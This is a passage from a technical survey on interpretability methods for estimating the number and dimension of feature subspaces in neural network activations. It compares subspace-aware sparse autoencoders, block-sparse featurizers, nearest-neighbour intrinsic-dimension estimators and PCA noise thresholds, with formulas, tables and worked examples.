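Further evidence suggests that the subspaces are meaningful. In one GPT-2 layer, different subspaces held the current token, its position, the previous token and the topic of the text. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger language model, Huang and Hahn used prompts that gave the wrong field for a person, for example by saying that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. The model could either repeat the false statement or answer from what it had learned in training. One 256-dimensional subspace mainly affected answers from training, and a 64-dimensional one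 mainly affected copying from the prompt.

These results don't settle the number of subspaces, however, as the runs with the most thorough neighbour search and the longer training show:

| Merging threshold | Subspaces in layers 4, 6, 8 and 9 | Concentration score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0.66 |
| 0.03 | 9, 9, 9, 10 | 0.65 |
| 0.04 | 11, 11, 12, 13 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 12, 15, 14, 15 | 0.71 |

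The two best settings have the same rounded score but differ by up to four subspaces in a layer. Across all 24 settings, the number of subspaces ranged from 5 to 19. In the toy test with four groups, any threshold between 0.03 and 0.49 would have led to the same mergers. GPT-2 has no such gap between dependent and independent subspaces.

Several runs probably ended with nine subspaces because of the training schedule. NDM started with 24 subspaces of 32 dimensions and, in each merging round, merged at most one pair for every eight subspaces. These runs had time for ten rounds within the limit of 100,000 training steps. If fractions round down, ten rounds at the maximum rate leave exactly nine subspaces. With more frequent merging, a threshold of 0.02 gave five or six.

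The starting size of 32 is a more serious obstacle to estimating dimensions. With it, the method could find a plane for the months or a six-dimensional subspace for character counts only as a small part of a larger subspace. Huang and Hahn acknowledge this and suggest that a variable with few values, such as sentiment, may occupy a tiny subspace.

They also tried other ways of choosing the sizes. One starts from the whole space, tries several ways to split it in two, keeps the split with the least mutual information and then splits the parts further. This produces a tree, which could be useful if features have sub-features, but it took longer and worked no better. On the test with years, the splitting method concentrated the effect in a subspace of 162 dimensions, compared with 64 for the merging method. Both methods evidently located the information, but their estimates of how many dimensions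 it needs differ widely.

Another attempt trained one network to estimate the mutual information between two subspaces while training the rotation to reduce it. This barely reduced the mutual information. Training the rotation to make each subspace hard to predict from the other worked better, but left much more dependence than splitting did. Huang and Hahn think optimisation difficulties may have caused these failures, so the failures do not rule out the ideas.

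### Subspace-aware sparse autoencoders

Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) allows more blocks than NDM, because the blocks need not be perpendicular or fit into the space side by side. An encoder computes $r$ coefficients for each of $K$ blocks. SASA keeps the $s$ blocks whose coefficient vectors are longest, sets the others to zero and adds up the contributions of the blocks it kept. Training minimises

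$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|h_i-\hat h_i\|^2+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^K\|D_kE_k\|_*.$$

Here $E_k$ and $D_k$ are the encoder and decoder matrices of block $k$, so $D_kE_k$ maps an activation to that block's contribution. The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Penalising it pushes weak directions towards zero, so a block can use fewer than $r$ dimensions. The user chooses the number of blocks, their maximum width and the number active at once. Training determines only how many dimensions each block uses. For GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi used 4,096 blocks of width 6, with 20 active per token.

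They prove that this objective recovers a single feature correctly. The theorem assumes noise-free activations spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ in a $d$-dimensional subspace, blocks at least $d$ wide, one active block, and $0<\lambda<t^2/d$. At every global minimum, one block handles almost all the activations, and its map spans exactly the feature's subspace. Splitting the sphere between two blocks would not help, because each part still varies in all $d$ directions, so both blocks would need $d$ dimensions and each would incur the penalty.

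The theorem does not extend to activations that contain several features. For these, the encoder also has to identify which blocks are active, a problem that Dalili and Mahdavi leave open. Training also might not reach a global minimum.

SASA was tested without its nuclear-norm penalty on synthetic activations in 768 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of four out of 256 features plus a little noise. The table shows how many units each method used to represent a feature of known dimension, where a unit is one direction for an SAE and one block for SASA.

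| Method | $d=1$ | $d=4$ | $d=8$ | $d=12$ | $d=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, 64 active directions | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| SAE, 32 active directions | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |
| SASA, width 16, 4 active blocks | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| SASA, width 8, 4 active blocks | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

With 64 active directions, the SAE used about two directions per dimension, probably because its coefficients cannot be negative and it therefore needs one direction for each end of an axis. With 32 active directions, the number of directions it used for 16-dimensional features rose sharply, as the covering argument predicts, and it captured only 47% of their variance.

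SASA was much more stable, and with blocks of width 16 it used close to one block per feature. The test was favourable, though, because there were exactly 256 such blocks for 256 features, and the number of blocks active at once was also correct. With width 8, a 12-dimensional feature took up two blocks, so a researcher who didn't know the true dimensions would count it as two features.

A second test, of the penalty itself, used 128 features with one to eight dimensions and 128 blocks of width 10. Dalili and Mahdavi defined a block's effective rank as the number of singular values needed to reach 90% of the sum of their squares. The penalty lowered the average rank from 7.1 to 4.2 for blocks matched to one-dimensional features, and from 8.1 to 7.9 for blocks matched to eight-dimensional features. The penalty therefore moves the ranks in the right direction, but a one-dimensional feature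 still appears to have about four dimensions.

A stronger penalty might remove more of the unused directions, but it could damage features with more dimensions. If all features are equally strong, an eight-dimensional feature has an eighth as much variance per direction as a one-dimensional one. The theorem's condition, $\lambda<t^2/d$, is then eight times stricter for the eight-dimensional feature, so a single penalty may not suit both.

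On GPT-2, SASA represented concepts more compactly than ordinary SAEs with as many directions. Dalili and Mahdavi took ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, colours and countries, and used either one SASA block or up to six SAE directions to predict which member of a family a token named. The block was 86% accurate, compared with 69% for the best SAE. In Mistral-7B, removing the subspace of a block selected for months lowered the model's probability of naming a month from 86% to 41%. SASA's reconstructions preserved GPT-2's predictions slightly less well than the SAEs' did, scoring 98.7% against 99.6% or more.

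Blocks and features did not match one to one. In GPT-2, a single six-dimensional block responded to days, months, years and seasons, which occupied different regions within it. In Mistral-7B, eight blocks responded to the names of months, and the two most active contributed 67% of the total. Counting blocks would therefore treat several calendar features as one in GPT-2 and the months as several features in Mistral-7B.

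### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel and colleagues' block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) also keep a few whole blocks and add up their contributions, but they leave out SASA's penalty on rank. The user fixes the number of blocks and gives all of them the same width. There are three versions:

- The vanilla version learns the encoder and decoder separately and keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest coefficient vectors.
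- The Grassmannian version keeps blocks in the same way, but makes the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the same matrix for encoding and decoding.
- The group lasso version penalises the lengths of the coefficient vectors and switches off blocks whose vectors are shorter than a learned threshold.

On synthetic data made by adding points from known lines and manifolds, the best-matching block reconstructed an average of 93% to 97% of the variance of each feature's contribution, close to the achievable 99%. A direction from an ordinary SAE reconstructed about 53%.

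To estimate dimensions in DINOv3, Fel and colleagues gave each block up to 16 dimensions and measured how many it used. They relied mainly on the stable rank, which compares the overall spread of a block's coefficients with the spread along the strongest direction. The stable rank levelled off at about 3, so they concluded that the model's features are roughly three-dimensional on average.

The conclusion depends on this choice of measure. Effective rank, which here reflects how evenly the variance is spread over the directions, was 60% to 66% of the width (about ten dimensions at width 16) for the vanilla and Grassmannian versions. The two measures are consistent if a typical block has one or two strong directions and many weak ones. For the group lasso version, effective rank was about 17% of the width, or just under three dimensions. So the estimated dimension of the same model's features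 varies more than threefold with the definition of rank and the version of the method.

A block of width 16 for the orientation of curves in InceptionV1, an older image model, shows how such a spread can arise. The block covers the full circle of orientations, while individual neurons and SAE directions each respond to a narrow range. It has 59% of its variance in a plane where the points go round once, 18% in a plane where they go round twice and 12% in a plane where they go round three times. As with the months, the linear dimension is 2, 4, 6 or more, depending on the variance cut-off.

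Fel and colleagues developed BSFs for vision and suspect that blocks suit language less well. They expect features that are hierarchical or change over time to need a different kind of unit.

### Splitting and merging

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the Grassmannian version on 128 planted features in a 128-dimensional space. Half the features were line segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, helices and tori. Each data point was the sum of four features. They used 256 blocks of width 3, with four active at once. For each feature, they found the block whose activity correlated most with that feature and measured how much of the feature's contribution the block reconstructed.

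| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single directions | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, directions grouped afterwards | 0.60–0.65 | 0.41–0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping an SAE's directions after training recovers much of the difference when features occur independently. It works less well when features tend to occur together, since grouping by joint activity can then combine directions from different features. The BSF's score did not change.

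But the BSF still split some features. Across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, features needed one block, two blocks or more than eight. Jerpelea and Ananthram counted needing more than eight as a failure. Every feature fitted into one block in at least one run, so none was too complex for a single block, and splitting depends partly on chance during training.

Jerpelea and Ananthram tried 128, 256 and 512 blocks, and splitting persisted in all three cases, even with 128 blocks for 128 features. In that case, every feature that occupies two blocks leaves one fewer for the rest, so some other features must share a block or go without one. A count of the blocks in use could still equal the number of features. Raising the number of active blocks from four to eight made splitting worse, and every feature split.

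Jerpelea and Ananthram tracked 83 pairs of blocks that split a feature between them and found that both blocks in a pair began to specialise in it at about the same time. Their subspaces first grew more similar, then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular, each covering a different part of the feature. A block learns only from data points on which it is active, which may reinforce early differences. Jerpelea and Ananthram acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete, because perpendicular parts would reconstruct the feature best if both blocks were active together, which the limit on active blocks discourages.

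The remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes how the BSF selects blocks. It considers them from strongest to weakest and skips any that overlaps noticeably with a block already selected. Two blocks that share a feature can then no longer both be used for the same data point, so each has to learn the whole feature. This makes them increasingly similar. Once their overlap passes a second, higher threshold, the method permanently excludes the block that has been selected less often. The tournament starts only after about 16 passes through the data, because many blocks overlap early in training and later learn different features.

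With correlated features, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. It also brings the number of blocks in use closer to the number of features, but it doesn't help determine their dimensions.

Equal block widths cause the opposite error as well. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three one-dimensional features in a single three-dimensional block. They therefore trained a BSF with 128 blocks of width 1, 38 of width 2 and 90 of width 3, in the hope that each feature would settle in a block of the right size. Four versions failed:

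- Selecting the blocks with the longest coefficient vectors favoured wide blocks, so most of the line segments ended up in blocks of width 3.
- Dividing each length by the square root of the block's width favoured blocks of width 1.
- Subtracting an adjustable charge for each dimension failed in a similar way.
- Replacing the fixed number of active blocks with a threshold and a penalty on that number did not help either.

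Dividing by the square root of a block's width can favor a block that is too narrow to represent the data. For points on a circle of radius 1, a two-dimensional block that contains the circle scores $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, everywhere. A one-dimensional block along the horizontal axis scores $|\cos\theta|$ at angle $\theta$. This is higher than 0.71 on half of the circle, even though the block can fully represent only the two points where the circle crosses that axis.

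Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that mixed widths would give a lower error than equal ones if every feature were in the right block. At least on these data, then, the problem is that training doesn't put every feature in the right block. Each feature ends up in a block early in training, and moving it to another would raise the error for some time before lowering it. This is important evidence against the idea that training can determine the block widths, because the available widths suited the planted features well and the data were much simpler than a language model's activations.

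### Guiding blocks with labels

*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) reduces splitting by training the BSF with labels that show which objects appear where in an image. It initializes some blocks with the main directions of variation of each labelled object. During training, it rewards one chosen block per object for reconstructing the difference between the object and its background, and one block, possibly the same one, for responding at the object's location.

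With 4,096 blocks of width 12 on DINOv3, a single guided block reconstructed 42.8% of that difference on average, compared with 21.4% for an unguided BSF. The guided version explained 76.9% of the variance of the activations, and the unguided version explained 80.4%. Chang and Krutsylo also tested the guided version on Jerpelea and Ananthram's planted features, where every block assigned to a feature recovered more than 90% of that feature's variance in every run.

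Blocks can therefore hold whole features when training has enough information to assign features to blocks. Some of the benefit extended to objects whose labels Chang and Krutsylo withheld. In a test with 75 blocks, the best guided block for a withheld object detected it in 66% of the image crops that contained it, compared with 57% for an unguided BSF at about the same rate of false alarms. But the user still sets the number and width of the blocks, and someone must know in advance which features to label.

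## Estimating dimension from distances to nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour methods don't need a preset number of blocks or a correct clustering, because they use only a point and the few points closest to it. Under the union model, a small enough neighbourhood usually contains points from just one subspace, so the distances between them can be used to estimate that subspace's dimension.

These methods can also be used on curved data, because a small piece of a smooth curve or surface is nearly flat. They measure intrinsic dimension, so they give the dimension of a subspace only if the points fill it. For an ideal calendar circle, they should return 1, even though the circle spans a two-dimensional subspace.

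### How the number of neighbours grows with distance

A ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions has a volume proportional to $r^d$. If the density of points is roughly constant nearby, the number $N(r)$ of points within distance $r$ grows at the same rate. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours on a curve, quadruples it on a surface and multiplies it by 64 in six dimensions. Comparing two radii therefore gives the dimension:

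$$\frac{N(r_2)}{N(r_1)} \approx \left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)^d, \qquad d \approx \frac{\log\,(N(r_2)/N(r_1))}{\log\,(r_2/r_1)}.$$

A point with 5 neighbours within distance 1 and 20 within distance 2 has a local dimension of about $\log 4/\log 2 = 2$. The density cancels, so the estimate does not depend on how crowded the region is, as long as the density changes little within the larger ball.

Levina and Bickel's maximum-likelihood estimator uses the distance to every neighbour instead of two counts. Let $r_j$ be the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour, and take the ball that reaches out to the $k$-th. The $k-1$ closer points should be scattered evenly over this ball, so each lies within distance $r$ of the centre with probability $(r/r_k)^d$. It follows that $\log(r_k/r_j)$ averages $1/d$ over these points. Inverting the observed average gives

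$$\hat d_k = \left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_k}{r_j}\right)^{-1}.$$

*A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) notes that dividing by $k-2$ instead of $k-1$ removes the bias in large samples, and that the variance is then $d^2/(k-3)$. With ten neighbours, the standard deviation is 38% of $d$, so the estimate from a single point in a six-dimensional subspace would typically fall between 4 and 8.

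A useful estimate therefore has to combine many points. Levina and Bickel took the ordinary mean of the local estimates. MacKay and Ghahramani later pointed out that, if the points are independent and share one dimension, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the harmonic mean. It averages the logarithms over all points before inverting, so local estimates of 3 and 6 combine to 4 instead of 4.5. Binnie and colleagues found the harmonic mean much more accurate for small neighbourhoods.

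### TwoNN and GRIDE

TwoNN, the method of Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, needs only the distances to the first and second neighbours. Its basic quantity is their ratio, $\mu = r_2/r_1$. The argument above, with $k=2$, gives

$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-d}, \qquad m \ge 1,$$

which is a Pareto law with shape $d$. In two dimensions, half of all points have a ratio above 1.41. In six dimensions the halfway mark is 1.12, and in 70 dimensions it is 1.01.

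For $n$ points, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^n \log \mu_i}.$$

Suppose five points have ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.5. The natural logarithms add up to 2.06, so the estimated dimension is $5/2.06 = 2.4$. *intRinsic* (2021) includes an unbiased version in its software package for these methods. This version replaces $n$ with $n-1$ and gives 1.9.

Facco and colleagues originally fitted a straight line instead. They sorted the ratios, computed the share $F$ of points at or below each one, and plotted $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\mu$. They then fitted a line through the origin and took its slope as the dimension. They also advised leaving out the largest ratios, which are the least reliable. Without the largest of the five ratios above, the slope is 2.9. With only five ratios, the standard error is about 45% of the dimension, so the three answers are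 consistent with one another. With 2,500 independent ratios, it would be about 2%.

Because TwoNN looks no further than the second neighbour, it needs the data to be flat and evenly dense only over a very small ball. But random errors in the data distort the smallest distances most. GRIDE, which *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2021) introduced, extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours. It usually compares the $2k$-th neighbour with the $k$-th, so the ratio is $\mu = r_{2k}/r_k$. The smaller ball then takes up a share $u = \mu^{-d}$ of the larger ball's volume, and this share has the density

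$$p(u) = \frac{[u(1-u)]^{k-1}}{B(k,k)}, \qquad 0 < u < 1,$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a normalising constant here. With $k=1$, every share is equally likely, which gives the Pareto law of TwoNN again. For larger $k$, a computer has to search for the $d$ that maximises the likelihood, but the idea is simple. The larger ball holds twice as many points as the smaller one, so it should have about twice the volume, and the ratio of the radii should be close to $2^{1/d}$.

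The number $k$ sets the neighbourhood scale. Discarding a random part of the data also lets TwoNN work at a larger scale, because the remaining neighbours are further apart. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, explains that GRIDE gives more stable estimates because it keeps all the points.

A larger scale is also risky, because the ball may include curvature, changes in density or part of another subspace. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) plots the estimate against $k$ and selects by eye a value where the estimate levels off. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) describes a version of GRIDE that adapts the scale to each point. A large $k$ helps less on clean data. Binnie and colleagues found that GRIDE often did well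 when they restricted it to the two nearest neighbours.

### Local PCA

Local PCA applies PCA to a point's neighbours and counts the directions with large variance. It measures the linear dimension of the data within a chosen radius, so the result can change with the radius even when the data are perfect.

Suppose points are spaced evenly around a circle, and local PCA counts every direction with more than 5% of the variance of the strongest one. On an arc of 57 degrees, the variance across the arc is 1.7% of the variance along it, so local PCA gives one dimension. On an arc of 115 degrees, the ratio is 7.1%, so it gives two. A TwoNN estimate would stay near 1 as long as the points are close together.

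The 5% rule is the default in scikit-dimension, a standard software package for this task, but there are many other rules. Binnie and colleagues tried eight of them on samples of 5,000 points, with 80 neighbours per point. For a curved six-dimensional manifold in a 36-dimensional space, the average estimates ranged from 5.3 to 11.1. For a 70-dimensional cube, they ranged from 1.0 to 55.2. Two of the rules could be tuned to give exactly 6 on the first data set, but only within a narrow range of thresholds that no one could have found without knowing the true dimension.

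The number of neighbours also limits the dimension that local PCA can return. A point and its $k$ neighbours span at most $k$ dimensions, so local PCA with 50 neighbours cannot return 70. Binnie and colleagues recommend that software warn the user when an estimate is close to this limit. Distance-based methods do not have this limit, and can even return more dimensions than the data have axes.

### From local dimensions to a number of subspaces

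Estimating a dimension at each point is not enough to determine the number of subspaces, and averaging the estimates can hide that there is more than one. If half the points lie on a line and half on a plane, the harmonic mean of the correct local dimensions is 1.33, although the line has dimension 1 and the plane has dimension 2.

*Data segmentation based on the local intrinsic dimension* (Allegra, Facco and colleagues, 2020) presents Hidalgo, a method that groups points by their local dimension. Hidalgo extends TwoNN by modelling the distance ratios as a mixture of Pareto distributions with different shape parameters, and it favours groupings that keep neighbouring points together. This can separate the line from the plane. But the ratios follow the same distribution on any two planes, so Hidalgo cannot distinguish a hundred planes from one. At best, it finds how many different dimensions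 occur, which is a lower bound on the number of subspaces.

Separating subspaces of equal dimension also requires their orientation, which local PCA provides. In *Multiscale Geometric and Spectral Analysis of Plane Arrangements*, Chen and Maggioni (2011) study how the singular values of a neighbourhood change as its radius grows. The spread of the points within a subspace grows in proportion to the radius, while the spread due to noise levels off. At suitable radii, there is a gap between the singular values for the subspace and those for the noise, and the number above the gap is the dimension. A spectral method then merges the local planes into a smaller set of global ones. The user does not have to supply the number of planes or their dimensions.

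*Hybrid Linear Modeling via Local Best-Fit Flats* (Zhang, Szlam and colleagues, 2012) also begins with local fits but chooses the radius differently. The method enlarges each neighbourhood while the fitting error, relative to the neighbourhood's size, keeps falling. A rise suggests that the neighbourhood has reached into another subspace. This produces many candidate flats (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents, which need not pass through the origin). A greedy procedure then selects a few that together fit all the data. The estimated number of subspaces is the number of flats selected before adding another improves the fit only slightly.

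These methods come closer than Hidalgo to estimating both the number and dimensions of the subspaces, but they assume that the data fill each subspace and include enough nearby points within it to fit a flat. On the calendar circle, the local fits would be short lines pointing in every direction in the plane. Merging similar lines would produce several one-dimensional pieces instead of one plane.

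### Accuracy on data without noise

Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, compared ten methods on 24 simulated manifolds of known dimension. They repeated the test 20 times, with 2,500 noise-free points in each sample. The table gives average estimates for eight of the manifolds.

| Manifold | True dimension | TwoNN | Maximum likelihood | DANCo | "Local PCA" |
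|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss roll (a rolled-up sheet) | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Paraboloid | 9 | 7.3 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Curved, with uneven density | 10 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| Sphere | 10 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Cube | 10 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Cube | 17 | 14.2 | 13.2 | 17.1 | 18.0 |
| Cube | 24 | 18.8 | 17.2 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Cube | 70 | 40.2 | 35.7 | 70.6 | 71.0 |

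DANCo compares the distances and angles between neighbours with those in simulated samples from balls of each candidate dimension, and picks the dimension that matches best. It had the lowest average error over all 24 manifolds, at 6.3%. TwoNN came second with 11.1%, and maximum likelihood had 18.8%.

The 71.0 in the last column is probably not a success for local PCA, because the figures suggest that the software ran PCA on each whole sample instead of on neighbourhoods. A small patch of a Swiss roll is nearly flat, so local PCA should find two dimensions, and with the 5% rule it did so in Binnie and colleagues' tests. The same rule gave 8.8 for the nine-dimensional paraboloid, where the table has 1.0. PCA on the whole sample counts the directions in which all the points together vary, which is almost right for a cube. The column's average error, 49.8%, was the worst of the ten methods.

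The distance-based methods need little data when the dimension is low. Below six dimensions, Binnie and colleagues often obtained accurate results from TwoNN and GRIDE with 625 or 1,250 points, while maximum likelihood and local PCA needed 2,500 to 5,000 for comparable results. A plane for the months would therefore be easy to identify as two-dimensional if the activations filled it evenly.

### Why high dimensions come out too low

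TwoNN underestimates the dimensions of the four cubes by 9%, 16%, 22% and 43%, so its relative error grows with dimension. The main reason is that in high dimensions even the nearest neighbours are far away relative to the size of the cloud. In a ball-shaped cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, a ball of half the radius around the centre holds a fraction $2^{-d}$ of the volume. For a point at the centre to have one neighbour that close on average, the sample must contain about 64 points in six dimensions, a million in 20 and $10^{21}$ in 70.

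A neighbourhood this large reaches past the edge of the data. In a solid cube, the share of points within 5% of the side length from some face is $1-0.9^d$, which is 19% in two dimensions, 65% in ten and 99.9% in 70. Part of the ball around such a point lies outside the cube and contains no data. The number of neighbours within distance $r$ then grows more slowly than $r^d$, so the estimated dimension is too low.

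The estimate is also more sensitive to such distortions in high dimensions. The median TwoNN ratio is 1.010 in 70 dimensions and 1.017 in 40, so a change of less than 1% in the ratio is enough to shift the estimate between 70 and 40.

The bias can be upward as well as downward, and it can arise without an edge. A sphere has no edge, but on spheres of more than two dimensions the number of points within a straight-line distance $r$ also grows more slowly than $r^d$, because the surface curves back on itself. Binnie and colleagues compared two six-dimensional spaces, a sphere and the set of all rotations of four-dimensional space. As the neighbourhoods grew, the maximum likelihood estimate settled below 6 for the sphere and above 6 for the rotations. They also point out that a cylinder of any dimension can have the same small share of its volume near its edge, so the edge effect need not grow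 with dimension.

Correcting the bias with a fixed formula is therefore risky. DANCo compares the data with simulated balls, which have the same edge effects as a cube. This helps explain why it does so well on cubes, but the comparison can mislead when the data look less like a ball. Huang, Chen and Chung drew points from a 70-dimensional bell curve and multiplied each by its own random factor, mostly between 0.8 and 1.3. This left the dimension unchanged, but DANCo's estimate fell to 22.8. The distance part of the method alone gave 71.2, so the error came from the angles. Their modified version, which ignores differences in the average angle, gave 66.7. Unnormalised activations also vary in length, so the original DANCo could fail on them in the same way.

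### Settings, curvature and uneven bending

Binnie and colleagues found that settings chosen to suit one data set often did badly on another, and that no method was satisfactory on curved data with more than six dimensions. They advise running several methods with a range of settings. Agreement between the results gives some reassurance, but distance-based methods can share a bias, as the cubes show.

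Curvature affects local PCA more than maximum likelihood. On a torus, the two-dimensional surface of a ring doughnut, larger neighbourhoods made local PCA wrongly estimate three dimensions at more points, starting on the inner side. Maximum likelihood made fewer such errors as the neighbourhoods grew. PCA requires the neighbours to lie close to a flat plane, whereas maximum likelihood uses only their distances from one point, which mild bending changes little. On bowl-shaped surfaces, maximum likelihood gave slightly lower estimates as the curvature increased.

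Most benchmarks contain spheres, cubes and other shapes that look much the same in every direction. *HomID* (Das, Iosue and Albert, 2025) instead uses five families of manifolds that look the same from every point but curve more in some directions than in others. The average error was 11.5% for TwoNN, 12.1% for local PCA and 19% for maximum likelihood. DANCo had errors of 13% to 19% on four families, but on the fifth its estimates averaged more than six times the true dimension.

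Das and colleagues also ran the methods on spheres with the same dimensions, number of axes and number of points. Nearly all the methods, with the exception of one family, did worse on the new manifolds than on the spheres. Stretching the spheres unevenly also made the estimates worse, which supports the idea that uneven bending causes the errors. But they could not explain why one family was unaffected, and they do not claim to have established the cause. They found no significant correlation between the errors and simpler properties such as local density or overall variance, so a researcher could not use those properties to predict which estimates to distrust.

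## How much noise a dimension estimate can bear

Cholaquidis, Cuevas and Pateiro-Lopez (2024) prove in *On consistent estimation of dimension values* that several estimators converge to a set's true dimension as the sample grows, provided that there is no noise and every point lies exactly on the set. Gaussian noise violates this condition because it can push a point in any direction. Noisy points therefore fill the whole activation space and, strictly speaking, have as many dimensions as it does. For this reason, Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, call estimation from noisy data "to some extent an ill-defined problem".

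Noise narrows the eigengap of a similarity graph and gives the matrices used in polynomial methods full rank. It is hard to say in general how much noise makes the original dimension undetectable, but for PCA on a single subspace, random matrix theory gives an exact limit.

### When a direction disappears

Consider $N$ points with $D$ coordinates and white noise, meaning noise that is independent from point to point and has the same variance $s$ in every direction. Along one direction, a signal adds variance $\theta$. With unlimited data, PCA would find a variance of $s+\theta$ in that direction and $s$ in all the others. In a finite sample, chance correlations make some noise directions look stronger than others, and the largest variance due to noise alone is close to $s(1+\sqrt{D/N})^2$. The signal produces a larger variance than this only if

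$$\theta > s\sqrt{D/N}.$$

*Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, 2005) proved that the change is abrupt in the limit of many points and coordinates. Above the threshold, the signal direction has a measured variance of about $(s+\theta)(1+\frac{D}{N}\cdot\frac{s}{\theta})$. Below it, the largest variance converges to its value for pure noise. The proof covers complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many points as coordinates. The paper also conjectured the same threshold for real data, and later work confirmed the conjecture and extended the result to samples with fewer points than coordinates.

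The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) illustrates the threshold with 500 coordinates, 1,000 points and $s=1$, which give a threshold of 0.71. A signal of variance 1.5 produces one eigenvalue clearly separate from the rest. With a signal of variance 0.5, the histogram of eigenvalues looks the same as for pure noise.

In the 4,096-dimensional activation space of Llama-3.1-8B, $\sqrt{D/N}$ is 0.64 for 10,000 activations and 6.4 for 100, so a direction needs ten times as much signal variance to be visible in the smaller sample. The noise has a total variance of $4{,}096s$, but 100 activations span at most 100 directions, so PCA measures a noise variance between $29s$ and $55s$ in each.

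This is a problem for methods that cut the data into small clusters and run PCA on each. If 10,000 activations form 100 equal clusters, a direction with signal variance $2s$ in every cluster is easy to detect in the pooled data but undetectable in any one cluster. Clustering still helps with directions that have signal variance in only one cluster. Pooling divides that variance by 100, so the direction needs a signal variance of $64s$ within its cluster to be detectable in the pooled data, but only $6.4s$ to be detectable in the cluster alone.

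PCA can recover much weaker directions when the activations are labeled. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count before running PCA. With 10,000 activations spread evenly over 100 known values, averaging lowers the noise variance from $s$ to $s/100$ and leaves 100 points. The threshold is then $0.064s$, a tenth of its value for the 10,000 separate activations. A direction that PCA cannot find without labels may therefore still be in the data.

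### Choosing a cut-off

Gavish and Donoho (2013) show in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/√3* that keeping every direction whose measured variance exceeds the noise limit keeps too many if the aim is to remove noise. When a signal is only just detectable, PCA estimates its direction so poorly that including it adds more error than it removes.

Their rule applies to the singular values of the data matrix, which are the square roots of $N$ times the variances if the data have mean zero. Let $n$ be the larger of $D$ and $N$, and $\beta$ the smaller divided by the larger. The rule keeps singular values above $\lambda_*(\beta)\sqrt{ns}$, where

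$$\lambda_*(\beta)=\sqrt{2(\beta+1)+\frac{8\beta}{(\beta+1)+\sqrt{\beta^2+14\beta+1}}}.$$

For a square matrix, this gives a threshold of $4/\sqrt3\approx2.31$, while the largest singular value due to noise is about 2 in the same units. One of the paper's examples has two signals, of strength 1.7 and 2.5. A signal of strength $x$ should appear at about $x+1/x$, which gives 2.29 and 2.90. Both exceed 2, so a researcher looking for a gap would correctly count two dimensions. The rule would drop the weaker signal because 2.29 is slightly below the threshold.

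The table converts both criteria into the signal variance that a direction needs, as a multiple of $s$, for activations with 4,096 coordinates.

| Activations | To be detectable | To pass the Gavish–Donoho threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 45 |
| 4,096 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.064 | 1.02 |

The rule drops any direction with less signal than noise, so it can undercount dimensions even with unlimited data. It is still a good rule for cleaning up activations. Gavish and Donoho prove that, in their setting, it reconstructs the signal at least as well as keeping the true number of dimensions. The best number of directions to keep for reconstruction can therefore differ from the dimension of the subspace.

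If the noise level $s$ is unknown, Gavish and Donoho estimate it from the median singular value. This works when the signal has few dimensions, because the median singular value then comes from noise. For a square matrix, the threshold is 2.858 times the median. For 10,000 activations of Llama-3.1-8B, their approximate formula gives a threshold of about 2.05 times the median, or 4.2 times the median variance.

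Parallel analysis estimates the noise by shuffling the data:

1. Run PCA and record the variance of each component.
2. Shuffle the values of each coordinate among the points, separately for each coordinate, and run PCA again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Starting with the strongest component, keep components for as long as each has more variance than the component in the same position had in, say, 95% of the shuffled versions.

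Shuffling destroys the correlations between coordinates but keeps each coordinate's variance, so parallel analysis can handle noise that is stronger in some coordinates than in others. However, strong signals can hide weak ones, because the strong signals' variance remains in the shuffled data and looks like noise. For example, a direction that carries half the total variance, spread evenly over the coordinates, doubles the apparent noise. With 10,000 activations, a second direction would then need a signal variance of about $3.9s$ to be counted, instead of $0.64s$.

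### Why activations are not signal plus white noise

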